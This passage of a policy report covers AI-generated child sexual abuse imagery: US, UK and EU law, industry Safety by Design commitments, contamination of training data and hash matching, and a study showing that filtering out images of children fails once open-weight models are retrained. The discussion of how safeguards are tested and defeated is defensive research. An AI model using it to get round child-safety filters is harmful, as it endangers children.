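The older exception is obscenity. Under the test the Supreme Court set in 1973, a work is obscene if it appeals, by community standards, to a "prurient" (unhealthy) interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. States can ban the sale of obscene works, but the Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that they can't punish someone merely for possessing one at home. Georgia argued that it was protecting Stanley's mind from the effects of obscene films, but the Court held that the state had no right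 to do so.

Images of real child abuse have had no First Amendment protection since *New York v. Ferber* (1982), whether or not they are obscene. The Court reasoned mainly that such an image is a permanent record of the abuse, that its circulation adds to the harm to the child, and that its sale gives people a motive to commit more abuse. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court applied similar reasoning to possession at home. It distinguished *Stanley* on the ground that Ohio was protecting the victims, not the viewer's mind.

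Congress then tried to extend the ban to images made without a child. A 1996 law covered any picture, including a computer-generated one, that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court found that the law, which wasn't limited to obscene works, threatened serious films about teenage sexuality, such as versions of *Romeo and Juliet*. It also held that *Ferber* didn't apply, because nobody had abused a child to make the images.

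The government had offered four other justifications. It argued that abusers could use virtual images to groom children, that the images encouraged viewers to commit abuse, that banning them would help to shut down the market for real material, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a given image was real. The Court rejected all four. It found only a remote connection between the images and later abuse. It found the market argument implausible, because producers who could sell fictional images would have little reason to risk prosecution by abusing real children. On the problem of proof, it held that the government can't suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

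That last argument is much stronger now than in 2002, when few computer-made pictures could pass for photographs. Justice Thomas wrote in a separate opinion that if technology ever made it impossible to enforce the laws against real abuse images, the government might have a compelling reason to restrict some lawful images.

Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which added section 1466A to the federal criminal code. This section covers obscene visual depictions of any kind, including drawings, of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. In March 2026 Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case of a client convicted under this section over a hand-drawn cartoon. The Act also rewrote the ban on computer-generated images to cover those "indistinguishable" from a real minor, but defendants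 can avoid conviction under that ban by proving that no real minor was involved.

### The Seventh Circuit's ruling on private possession

Courts weighed Section 1466A against the *Stanley* decision in the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man whom prosecutors accuse of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge. On 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) contains the full opinion.

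The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, which brought the case within Congress's power over commerce. The court answered that Stanley's reels of film had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material showing adults. The court replied that the decision had depended on where Stanley kept the films, not on what they showed.

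That left the question of whether obscene virtual images should be treated like real abuse images, which *Osborne* allows states to ban people from possessing even at home. The government repeated its arguments from *Free Speech Coalition* in 2002 about grooming, normalisation, the market and the difficulty of proof. The judges had "some misgivings" about applying a decision from before modern AI, but they held that only the Supreme Court could change it. *Free Speech Coalition* did leave room for stronger evidence linking virtual images to abuse. The court found that the government had offered none, and its own review of the research was inconclusive.

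The ruling concerns how one charge applies to one defendant and doesn't strike down section 1466A. It covers possession at home, and the government conceded that the images don't depict any actual child and can't be linked to one. The other three charges still stand, and no jury has yet decided whether Anderegg did what prosecutors allege. Courts elsewhere in the United States don't have to follow the decision.

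The 2002 ruling also doesn't cover altered photographs of real children. Federal law separately bans images modified to show an "identifiable minor". The Supreme Court didn't rule on that ban, but observed that such images affect the interests of real children and are closer to those in *Ferber*. Several appeals courts have since upheld convictions for altered images.

Jankowicz (2026), in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, objects that the court ignored where AI models get their abilities. Researchers found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, she writes, so real children were "used" to make what it produces. (She also discusses a lawsuit in which an abuse survivor, under the name Jane Doe, is suing xAI over its Grok model.)

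This is a serious argument, and the Supreme Court has never considered it. Two of the three appeal judges raised a version of it in a separate opinion, suggesting that demand for training images might increase demand for real abuse material. They said the record contained too little evidence to decide the matter and asked the Supreme Court for guidance. But Jankowicz goes too far in suggesting that AI-generated CSAM necessarily depends on images of abuse, since a model trained only on lawful pictures may be able to produce it. A court would probably want evidence about the particular model.

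### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, or to threaten to do so. It expressly covers realistic computer-made images. If the person shown is a minor, consent is irrelevant, and prosecutors must instead show that the publisher meant to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is three years for images of minors and two for images of adults.

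Since May 2026 the Act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. Free-speech groups fear that platforms will delete lawful pictures to be safe, because the deadline is short and the Act gives the person who posted the image no formal right of reply. The worry is reasonable for images of adults but less so for sexual images of children, which are seldom lawful to publish.

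The duty to remove an image begins only when somebody complains, so the victim first has to know that the image exists. The Act doesn't require makers of image generators to build in safeguards, and it doesn't ban nudification tools.

### Why safety testing needs legal protection

A developer who wants to know whether a model's safeguards work has to try to defeat them. If a safeguard fails during the test, the tester has produced CSAM, which may be a crime whatever the motive. The law can therefore deter the people best placed to find a weakness before an abuser does. This legal risk also makes it harder for providers to meet the EU's safeguards test, which requires measures that "demonstrably" work.

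Under English law, having a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing an indecent photograph of a child, but the Protection of Children Act 1978 provides no such defence for making one. The Act's exceptions for making cover work such as criminal investigations, and it is unclear whether a company testing its own product would qualify.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 deals with this by letting ministers authorise testers. When the government announced the scheme in November 2025, it expected to choose AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF, and to set conditions on how they handle any images. The scheme also covers tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. The scheme doesn't require testing, however. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, argued that it should be mandatory, because the companies with the weakest safeguards have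 the least reason to volunteer.

The EU relies on a defence instead of a licence. Its CSAM ban doesn't apply where national law recognises that someone had a legal right to act. The recitals give the example of "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Because the defence has to exist in national law, a tester could be safe in one member state and at risk in another, at least until the Commission or national lawmakers clarify the matter.

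American testers have less protection. Neither section 1466A nor the main federal child pornography statute has a general exemption for safety testing. Both offer a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them. That might help a person who comes across an image by accident, but a testing programme could not rely on it. The *Anderegg* ruling doesn't help much either, since testers usually work in offices rather than at home and the court did not dismiss the charge of producing the images.

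### Two images under three legal systems

Suppose an adult uses an image generator at home and keeps the result on a laptop without showing it to anyone. He either alters an ordinary photograph of a real fourteen-year-old or has the generator invent a child. In either case, the result looks like a photograph and meets the local definition of CSAM, and an American court would find it obscene.

In England, the image in both cases is an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph, and the man has committed one offence by making it and another by possessing it.

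In the EU, whether a realistic image of a fictional child is illegal can depend on the country. Directive 2011/93/EU requires member states to criminalise making and possessing CSAM, but it lets them exempt realistic images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use, if the maker used no real abuse material and there is no risk that the image will spread. The first condition would be hard to establish for a model with unknown training data. An altered photograph ought to be a clearer case because it shows a real child, but the 2011 text doesn't mention deepfakes, which is one reason for the revision.

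In the United States, the altered photograph is illegal to make and to possess, even at home. A court in Wisconsin would have to dismiss a charge under section 1466A for possessing the image of the fictional child, because the man has a constitutional right to keep it. Prosecutors could still charge him with producing the image, and he could face prison. The Seventh Circuit considered only the possession charge, so a later appeal could test whether the production charge is constitutional.

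If the man posts either image online, he commits a crime in all three systems. The Take It Down Act applies only to the altered photograph, because only that image shows an identifiable person who can ask for its removal. The Act's 48-hour removal deadline therefore does not apply when an American platform receives a complaint about the image of the fictional child, but federal law still requires the platform to report apparent child pornography that it knows about.

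The law differs most for the company behind the generator. In the EU, it could be fined for either image if the result was foreseeable and reproducible and its safeguards were inadequate. In the UK, the new offence would apply if someone had made or adapted the generator for this purpose. Ofcom would regulate a general-purpose service if the Online Safety Act covers it. None of the American statutes described here requires the company to prevent either image.

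## Rules adopted by AI companies and model hosts

American law leaves most prevention to companies, so their voluntary rules matter a great deal. The main industry-wide set is the Safety by Design commitments, which Thorn arranged in April 2024 with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that works on the social effects of technology. According to Thorn (2024), ten companies signed at the start: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai (which runs a website where people share models), Google, Meta, Metaphysic (which makes AI effects for film studios), Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July.

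Some important companies have not signed the commitments, including Hugging Face, a large model host that helped to write the paper behind them, and xAI, the company behind Grok. Mistral has signed, but the image generator it offers its users comes from Black Forest Labs, which has not. As of April 2025, Mistral had not confirmed what Black Forest Labs does to prevent CSAM, according to *Safety by Design*, Thorn's first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025).

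### What the commitments ask for

The commitments have three headings, which cover a model's training, release and later maintenance. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) divides them into 23 measures and names the kinds of company that should take each one. The table lists the main measures.

| Who | Develop | Deploy | Maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Keep CSAM out of training data, test for misuse, mark outputs as AI-generated | Check requests and results, act against abusive users, release in stages | Keep safeguards up to date, label AI material in reports to hotlines |
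| Model hosts | Ban abusive use of the models they build themselves | Assess models before offering them, let users report dangerous ones | Remove models built to make CSAM, reassess the others |
| Search engines | – | – | Remove links to nudification tools and to models built to make CSAM |
| Social platforms | – | – | Ban, detect, report and remove CSAM, including AI-generated CSAM |

Thorn asks only the developers of closed models to check requests and results. It asks open-weight developers to keep pictures of children out of any training data that includes adult sexual content (the next section covers how well such filtering works). Thorn rates the expected benefit of testing models and cleaning training data as "significant", but that of a written ban on AI-generated CSAM as only "incremental".

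Some companies signed up only to the broad principles, not to all 23 measures. Meta accepted the principles "to be applied as appropriate", and noted that the promise to remove harmful tools covers only search engines and public hosts of other people's models. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* is more specific and follows Thorn's list closely.

### What the companies say they did

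Portnoff and Simpson cover the year to April 2025. The figures come from the companies, and Thorn didn't audit them. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied only links to their own reports.

Civitai counted 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on child exploitation, showed users 1.69 million warnings and banned 21,842 accounts for various violations. Invoke counted 3,302 such prompts. Google tested its models with more than 19,000 prompts designed to expose weaknesses, and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024. It also reported more than 600 uploads of apparent CSAM to its AI products. Anthropic reported 859 uploads, although its models didn't produce images at the time. OpenAI and Meta described their safeguards but gave Thorn no counts.

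Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) presents hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and the removal of hundreds of models built to make abuse imagery as the year's successes. These totals mostly describe one website, Civitai, which accounts for about 99% of the blocked prompts with published counts and all of the removed models. Google or OpenAI may well have blocked more, but publishing a count can easily make a company look worse than those that don't.

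One of Civitai's figures is also inconsistent. In October 2024 the company reported that it had stopped more than 400 attempts to upload models built to make CSAM, according to Thorn (2025). Six months later, its total since joining the commitments was 380. A running total can't fall, so Civitai must have corrected an error or changed how it counted. The difference is small, but an auditor would have asked Civitai to explain it.

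No second annual report seems to have appeared. Thorn now expects yearly reports from companies "who choose to participate", and in August 2026 its progress page still pointed to the first report. In December 2025 Thorn and the UK's AI Security Institute released a safety protocol for developers and model hosts. OpenAI published a "Child Safety Blueprint" in April 2026, and *OpenAI Launches 'Child Safety Blueprint' Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as a policy framework. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, along with support for investigators. These new promises and tools don't replace a yearly account of whether the signatories kept their earlier promises.

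### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read a company's published rules, look for a child-safety section in a model's documentation, or see whether a search engine still lists nudification services. They can also generate a harmless picture and check whether the file records that AI produced it. As an example of a gap visible from outside, Portnoff and Simpson note that Civitai's search box showed no warning in response to an obviously abusive query.

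The measures that probably matter most are much harder to verify. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data or confirm how many prompts a filter blocked. They also face the legal risks of testing, and Meta told Thorn that the law limits even the company's own tests. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues argue in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that existing safety research relies on assumptions that don't fit these legal and ethical constraints.

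One partial solution, suggested by Thorn, is to test separately for the two lawful abilities that a model might combine, depicting children and producing adult sexual content. Thorn also suggests connecting the generator directly to a classifier, which returns a score without anyone rendering an image. A third partial solution is Stability AI's commitment to work with law enforcement agencies, where possible, to test its models legally. Any of these could support an independent audit, but the 2025 progress report doesn't include an audit.

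### When a signatory falls short

Companies that break the commitments face no fines. Thorn describes three ways to hold companies to account: publishing their progress, turning the measures into technical standards that auditors could use, and advising lawmakers. In October 2024, Civitai and Metaphysic reported no progress since July. Civitai cited other priorities, and Metaphysic was busy raising money. Thorn published this, repeated its list of unfinished work, and kept both companies in the scheme.

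Even the publicity is uneven. Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended quarterly reports for everyone, but eight of the eleven companies agreed only to annual ones, as Portnoff (2025) notes. These eight include all the largest. Thorn also lists a company's unmet commitments only if the company agrees to that analysis. Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral have such lists, while Google, Meta and OpenAI do not. That isn't evidence that the larger companies have fewer gaps. (Thorn also supplies detection software to OpenAI, one of the companies it reports on, which is another reason to want an outside auditor.)

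Standards might eventually help. According to Thorn, a working group at the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard, voted in September 2025 to send a draft based on Safety by Design to a formal ballot. An IEEE "recommended practice" is voluntary, but a regulator or large customer could ask a company to follow it.

### How four companies treat the difficult cases

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Civitai all ban CSAM. Their rules differ where the law is unclear or varies from country to country.

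All four apply their rules to at least some images of children who don't exist. The November 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* bans CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", as well as sexual roleplay involving minors. It also bans shaming minors for their body type and encouraging them to diet in unhealthy ways. OpenAI treats fictional stories that put minors in sexual or abusive situations as a violation too, and bans the accounts responsible.

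Google's guidelines for its Gemini app prohibit outputs that exploit or sexualise children. Across its services, Google also reports cartoons and computer-generated images that it considers CSAM, including hundreds of thousands in 2024. Meta's rules cover both AI-generated and other media. Civitai has the broadest rule for realistic pictures, because it bans models intended to make photorealistic depictions of minors, sexual or not. It has struggled to apply a consistent rule to children drawn in an anime style, so its senior moderators decide the hard cases.

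None of the four gave Thorn a separate rule for adults who look young. Software often makes the first decision, based only on appearance. OpenAI uses a classifier to predict whether a picture shows someone under 18, so it may treat a youthful 22-year-old as a minor. An invented person has no real age to check. Metaphysic told Thorn that its age-estimation tools generally perform worse than its detector for sexual content, which is about 95% accurate. Mistakes near the age of 18 therefore seem unavoidable, and a company can only choose whether to err towards treating adults as minors or minors as adults.

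An image can break these rules without showing nudity. OpenAI bans "non-nude child exploitation content", and Meta prohibits implicit sexualisation even when the picture appears harmless. Meta also removes accounts devoted to sharing images of children if the captions and comments focus on the children's appearance. That rule could cover the holiday snapshot in Greijer and Doek's example, where the sexual use comes from the setting. The rule works better on a social network than in an image generator, because a generator has no access to the captions that people add later.

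OpenAI restricts edits to photographs of minors, while Google uses machine learning to look for signs of exploitation in prompts and uploads. Civitai doesn't accept uploaded pictures in the image generators on its own servers. This prevents misuse of a real child's photograph there, but it also removes a feature that many people use innocently.

OpenAI was the only one of the four to tell Thorn about an exception for medicine. It bans child nudity but applies "certain thresholds" to particular contexts, such as medical images. It didn't say what those thresholds are, so a paediatrician can't easily tell in advance whether the service will accept a request. None of the four described an exception for education.

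### Why the rules go further than the law

A company such as OpenAI can refuse to generate images that American lawmakers could not ban, because the First Amendment limits what the government can prohibit but doesn't require a company to produce any image. A provider with customers in many countries also has a practical reason to adopt one strict rule rather than apply each country's definition.

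Legal tests often depend on someone's purpose, local standards of decency or a work's artistic value, which a filter can't reliably judge from a prompt. Companies therefore use rougher signs, such as apparent age and nudity. They also leave a margin for error, because a filter that is too lax may result in harm to a child and prosecution for the company, while one that is too strict usually just annoys a customer.

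Some customers annoyed by these rules have good reasons for their requests. A doctor may want an illustration of the stages of puberty, and a teacher may need drawings for a lesson about unwanted touching. A novelist who writes about abuse to condemn it could break OpenAI's rule on fictional stories. Thorn acknowledges that removing too much training data can make a model worse at unrelated tasks, and that classifiers may work less well for some skin tones. It recommends human review and a way to appeal for people who believe a company has made a mistake.

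A false alarm can have more serious effects than a refused prompt. Invoke told Thorn that its prompt filter favours false positives over misses. It also filed 3,302 reports with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, and this equals the number of prompts it detected. If it reported every flagged prompt, some of those reports probably concern people who did nothing wrong. Invoke added that it had not found a case its filter missed, but a company that relies on a filter is unlikely to notice such cases.

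None of the companies told Thorn how many lawful requests they refuse, so the overall effect on lawful users is unknown. Strict rules seem justified for realistic pictures of children's bodies, since doctors and teachers can usually turn to existing textbooks and illustrators. The case for strict rules is weaker for non-sexual drawings and serious fiction, where a refusal protects children less directly.

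### After the developer loses control

Websites that host open-weight models can still limit how easily people find them. Thorn advises hosts never to offer a model built to make CSAM. If a model has another purpose but can produce CSAM, Thorn advises the host to withhold it until it is fixed, or to remove the download and run the model only on its own servers, where the host can filter requests. Civitai already runs some models this way, but people can still use copies they downloaded earlier.

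By April 2025 Civitai had removed 258 models built to make CSAM and 19 nudification tools. It had also taken down 282 models after finding they could produce CSAM or other exploitative material, and 15 of these returned with new protections. The counts of 258 and 282 may overlap. The company uses hash matching to block new uploads of the models it has removed, and searches its collection daily for other copies. But it did not yet assess new models before publishing them, so a dangerous model could stay available until a user complained.

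Nudification tools are harder for a host to recognise. Invoke blocks models on a list that Thorn maintains, but it told Thorn that it can't reliably distinguish a model built to undress people from one that is merely able to. A tool's purpose is often clear from its advertising. This suggests that search engines, social networks and app stores, which see how a tool is marketed, may be better placed to act than a company that sees only the file.

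Google removed more than a million web addresses from its search results in 2024 because they led to CSAM. The pages stayed online because Google doesn't control them. OpenAI uses the IWF's list of abuse pages to filter ChatGPT's search results, and keeps its own list of nudification sites to exclude. Meta bans the promotion of nudification apps, checks advertisements and the pages they link to, and has begun sharing information about these apps with other companies. It says operators often come back under new web addresses. In October 2025 Thorn still called hosting and search "untapped chokepoints", because companies weren't consistently assessing models or removing abusive tools from search results.

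App stores can reject an app, remove it later or close its developer's account. Google Play's rules prohibit apps that exploit children or generate sexual deepfakes without consent. But Thorn left app stores out of its 2024 measures to focus on companies with more influence over the models. As a result, the progress report has no figures for removed apps, even though Google is a signatory.

The 2024 measures don't give payment companies a role either, although they could refuse to serve businesses that sell nudification services. Refusing would reduce a seller's income even if they moved to a new web address or used a model that nobody can recall. It wouldn't affect someone who runs free software at home. Payment data can also help a service keep out people it has banned, and Invoke uses card details from its payment processors this way.

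All these figures count removals but don't measure their effect on abuse. A model that Civitai removed an hour after upload counts the same as one that thousands of people had already downloaded. The figures would be much more useful if hosts also published how long each model had been available and how many times it had been downloaded before removal.

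## Removing images from training data

Developers can first act to prevent AI-generated CSAM when they choose the images a model will learn from. Until late 2023, researchers thought that image generators produced abuse imagery only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children (Fortune, 2023). Then David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, checked whether the training data contained illegal images.

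### Suspected abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION compiled it for open research on large models, but companies used it too. Hendrix (2023) notes that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on it. LAION (2023) pointed out when the news broke that the list contains no images, but anyone who trains a model on it has to download the pictures first.

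Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined hash matching with classifiers to look for known and new material. He found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media. The researchers didn't look at any abuse images themselves. They sent the matches to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could, as the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains.

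The confirmed images make up about one in 5.8 million of the links. It is hard to say how much such a small share contributed to what Stable Diffusion can produce, and the finding doesn't rule out the older explanation that models combine lawful pictures. But each image records the abuse of a real child, and nobody should train a commercial product on these images, whatever their effect on what it can produce.

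LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its findings. It complained that it had learned of the problem from a journalist, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. The IWF and the Canadian centre supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known files and web addresses, and Thiel supplied more. LAION removed the 2,236 links that matched, including all 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed (LAION, 2024).

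LAION's figure of 2,236 is a fair upper bound for exact copies of known files, but not for all the abuse images the list could lead to. LAION calls it an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links. But LAION compared cryptographic hashes, which match only when two files are identical, so it would have missed a resized copy of a known picture. Thiel's 3,114 fingerprints produced only 1,714 matches, which suggests that exact matching misses some images. It would also have missed pictures that no hotline had ever seen.

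The new version also doesn't change models already trained on the original. LAION urged everyone who held the original to delete or clean it, but can't make them do so.

### What hash matching can remove

The easiest illegal images to remove are those that hotlines have already identified and recorded as digital fingerprints. A developer can compare these with the fingerprints of its training images, so its staff don't have to view abuse images and it avoids some of the legal risk of handling them. LAION did all its matching this way, using fingerprints it had computed in early 2023 for another purpose.

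Large companies now do this routinely. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes removing CSAM from training data and reporting confirmed cases to the authorities. Amazon found far more, and its experience shows that matching can also go wrong. In the first half of 2025 it sent NCMEC about 380,000 reports marked "Generative AI", at least 78% of the 485,000 that carried the label in that period. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that all of Amazon's reports came from scanning its training data for known material, and that none concerned an image made by AI. Journalists and politicians had taken them as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images.

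Many of Amazon's matches weren't CSAM. Perceptual hashing tolerates small changes to a picture, so someone has to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. Amazon chose a loose threshold and acknowledged that it produced a high percentage of false positives. A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning a dataset, since losing a few hundred thousand harmless pictures out of billions does little damage, but it is less suitable for deciding what to report to a clearing house. According to Pfefferkorn, the reports contained neither the file nor its hash. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) adds that Amazon removed the material before training its models but didn't tell child-safety officials where it had come from, which may have kept police from finding victims.

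A developer needs a classifier to find illegal images that aren't on any list, but classifiers don't work equally well for all children. In OpenAI's published tests of its new CSAM classifier, the main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images labelled as showing Black children, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues expect other companies' classifiers to have similar gaps, though nobody can check without published figures. A developer who cleaned training data with such a tool would leave behind a larger share of the abuse images of Black children than of those of other children.

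Filters for adult content are not enough to keep child abuse material out of training data. Thorn warns that general pornography filters can miss signs specific to this material. LAION filtered its links before the original release, but later concluded that filters weren't reliable enough without hash lists from expert organisations.

### Why lawful pictures matter too

Even if all CSAM is removed from its training data, a model may still combine what it learned from lawful pictures of children with what it learned from adult sexual content. Thorn therefore advises keeping the two apart in training data. It expects this to hinder both people who misuse a model directly and people who retrain it first. It also hopes to prevent innocent requests from producing abusive pictures.

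A developer could instead remove the adult content. LAION offers a stricter version of its cleaned dataset, which drops about 176 million links, or 3% of the total, to remove most of the sexual material. However, removing sexual content has a poor record so far. Stability AI trained the Stable Diffusion 2 models without the images a classifier scored as most likely to be sexual, but researchers later showed that the models could still produce explicit pictures, as Creţu and colleagues note. Runway, which makes video and image generators, tries to exclude sexual content involving either minors or adults, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

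The most drastic option is to remove every image of a person from the training data. OpenAI researchers did this in 2021 for a model called GLIDE, and afterwards they couldn't get it to draw people. Few customers want an image generator with that limitation, although it seems to solve the problem.

Removing only images of children from the training data is a compromise, and several large companies have pledged to follow recommendations that include it. Creţu and colleagues were the first to measure whether it works, in a study accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference.

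### How well software finds children

The first obstacle to removing images of children from training data is finding them. Creţu and colleagues counted anyone under 18 as a child, even if only part of the body was visible. They included paintings as well as photographs because a model can learn what children look like from either.

Researchers tested more than 20 methods for detecting children on two sets of hand-labelled pictures with captions. The first set had 10,000 pictures of people from Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a general collection from the web, and 1,675 of them showed a child. The second had 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a collection of pictures of faces, and 237 of them showed a child. The researchers left out 78 pictures across the two sets because the labellers couldn't agree on them.

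Some of the methods used only the caption, either searching for words such as "toddler" or asking a language model whether the text implied a child. Others used the image itself, estimating ages from faces or asking a model that can answer questions about images. The table shows the method with the highest recall in each group.

| What the method used | CC3M: recall | CC3M: false positive rate | LAION-Face: recall | LAION-Face: false positive rate |
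|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Searching captions helps because they sometimes mention a child whom the software fails to detect in the image, but it also adds many false alarms. The best method for CC3M searched for a long list of words anywhere in the caption, even inside other words. For example, searching for "brat" this way also flags captions containing "celebration". On the CC3M test set, adding the caption search caught about 100 more pictures of children and wrongly flagged about 2,000 more pictures without children.

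Creţu and colleagues then applied this method to the whole of CC3M, which had 2,267,817 pictures when they downloaded it. About 41.9% of the pictures contain people, and 16.9% of those show a child, which gives roughly 160,600 pictures of children. The method misses 6.1% of them:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

The filter removed 27.2% of the collection but left about 9,800 pictures of children. Only about 7% of the collection had shown a child, so roughly three quarters of the removed pictures showed no children. At the same rates, filtering a dataset of a billion pictures would leave more than four million pictures of children.

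The best method was too expensive and slow for the researchers to use on LAION-Face. Checking 34.3 million pictures would have cost about $23,400 in fees and taken more than 32 years if done one at a time. They used the CC3M method instead, which found 87.3% of the children but left about 519,000 pictures of children in the dataset. Part of this gap is due to budget, since a large company could pay for more computers or for people to check by hand.

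Another study reported 99% recall for a similar question-answering model. Creţu and colleagues attribute the difference to an easier test, which excluded drawings and paintings of children and included other images of children only if the captions contained family-related words. A developer who advertises 99% recall should therefore have to explain what its test counted as a child.

### Counting attempts

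A filter that leaves 9,800 pictures in the training data might still work if a model needed more than that to learn what a child looks like. Testing this requires training models and trying to misuse them.

Creţu and colleagues describe a model's security as a game against an opponent, an idea borrowed from cryptography. An opponent with access to the model's files may alter it before requesting a picture. The opponent wins if a judge decides that the model's picture shows what they wanted. The model is secure against that opponent if winning would take impractically long.

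No one can test every possible request, and there is no mathematical theory of image generators good enough to prove that none of them would work. The researchers therefore estimated how many tries a particular kind of opponent needs. For *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success is again

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

The study's measure of difficulty is the smallest *n* that brings this chance to 95%, which is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*), rounded up. As an illustration, *n* is 12 if *r* is 0.23 and 299 if *r* is 0.01. For small *r*, *n* is approximately 3 / *r*.

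Under this formula, a serious standard would be demanding. The researchers suggest that a developer might want misuse to take about 20 years. If making and checking one picture takes ten seconds, someone working without a break could make about 63 million attempts in that time, so *r* would have to be no more than about one in 21 million. At the same speed, a filter that stops 99% of attempts would delay a determined person by about 50 minutes.

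Real attempts aren't independent. People learn from their failures and so need fewer attempts, while a provider who notices the failures can suspend the account. The formula leaves out both effects, so its results are better for comparing two models than for predicting what a particular person would achieve.

### The experiment

The researchers could not legally test whether a model can generate CSAM, so they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. Like CSAM, these pictures combine the concept of a child with a second concept. Glasses can also make it harder to judge whether a face is a child's.

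The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, using the same design as the early versions of Stable Diffusion. In each pair, they trained one model on all the images and the other only on those that had passed the filter. They kept everything else the same as far as possible, including the order of the images, so that any difference between the two models would come from the filtering. They did this once with CC3M and once with LAION-Face.

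The researchers then asked for images of children wearing glasses and recruited people online to judge the results. The raters, who thought they were in an ordinary image-labelling study, scored their confidence that each picture showed a child in glasses from −3 to 3. Filtering lowered the scores by 2.4 points for CC3M and 2.1 points for LAION-Face, after adjustment for differences in style and quality. These are large drops on a seven-point scale, so the filter clearly had an effect.

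Removing images from the training data didn't do enough to prevent misuse. The filtered CC3M model gave a 95% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, and the filtered LAION-Face model gave the same chance in 9. Someone could make that many attempts in a few minutes. The model trained on the larger dataset was easier to misuse, and Creţu and colleagues expect the same of commercial models, which are trained on billions of images.

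These totals depend on what counts as a success. The researchers counted a picture whenever a rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child in glasses. Under a stricter rule, the filtered models would have needed more attempts, but probably not millions instead of a dozen.

The children in the filtered models' images also looked older: raters judged them to be about fifteen on average, compared with about seven and a half for the unfiltered models. This might make a model less useful to some offenders, and a few American states punish images of younger children more severely. But a fifteen-year-old is still a child, and an image of one can be just as illegal. The shift could also make later checks less reliable, because age-estimation software makes most of its consequential mistakes near 18.

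### Why filtering fails for open-weight models

Anyone who has a model's files can train it on what its developer left out. When the researchers retrained the filtered models, the protection almost disappeared. The CC3M model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered version, and the LAION-Face model needed no more. The children in the retrained models' images still looked about three years older than those in the unfiltered models' images.

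Filtering also made no measurable difference when the researchers adapted models to depict a particular child. The test used three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were compiled. Five people from the team's own circle judged the pictures, because it seemed wrong to show them to strangers without the children's consent. Such a small test could miss a modest effect, but the small differences it found went in opposite directions for the two datasets, so there is little sign that filtering helped. This is a serious weakness, because filtering does least to protect identifiable children, who could be harmed most.

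Better detection wouldn't help here. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested an existing version of Stable Diffusion on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data can't have included the character. The model couldn't draw the character from its name or a description. After retraining, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 out of 100 pictures.

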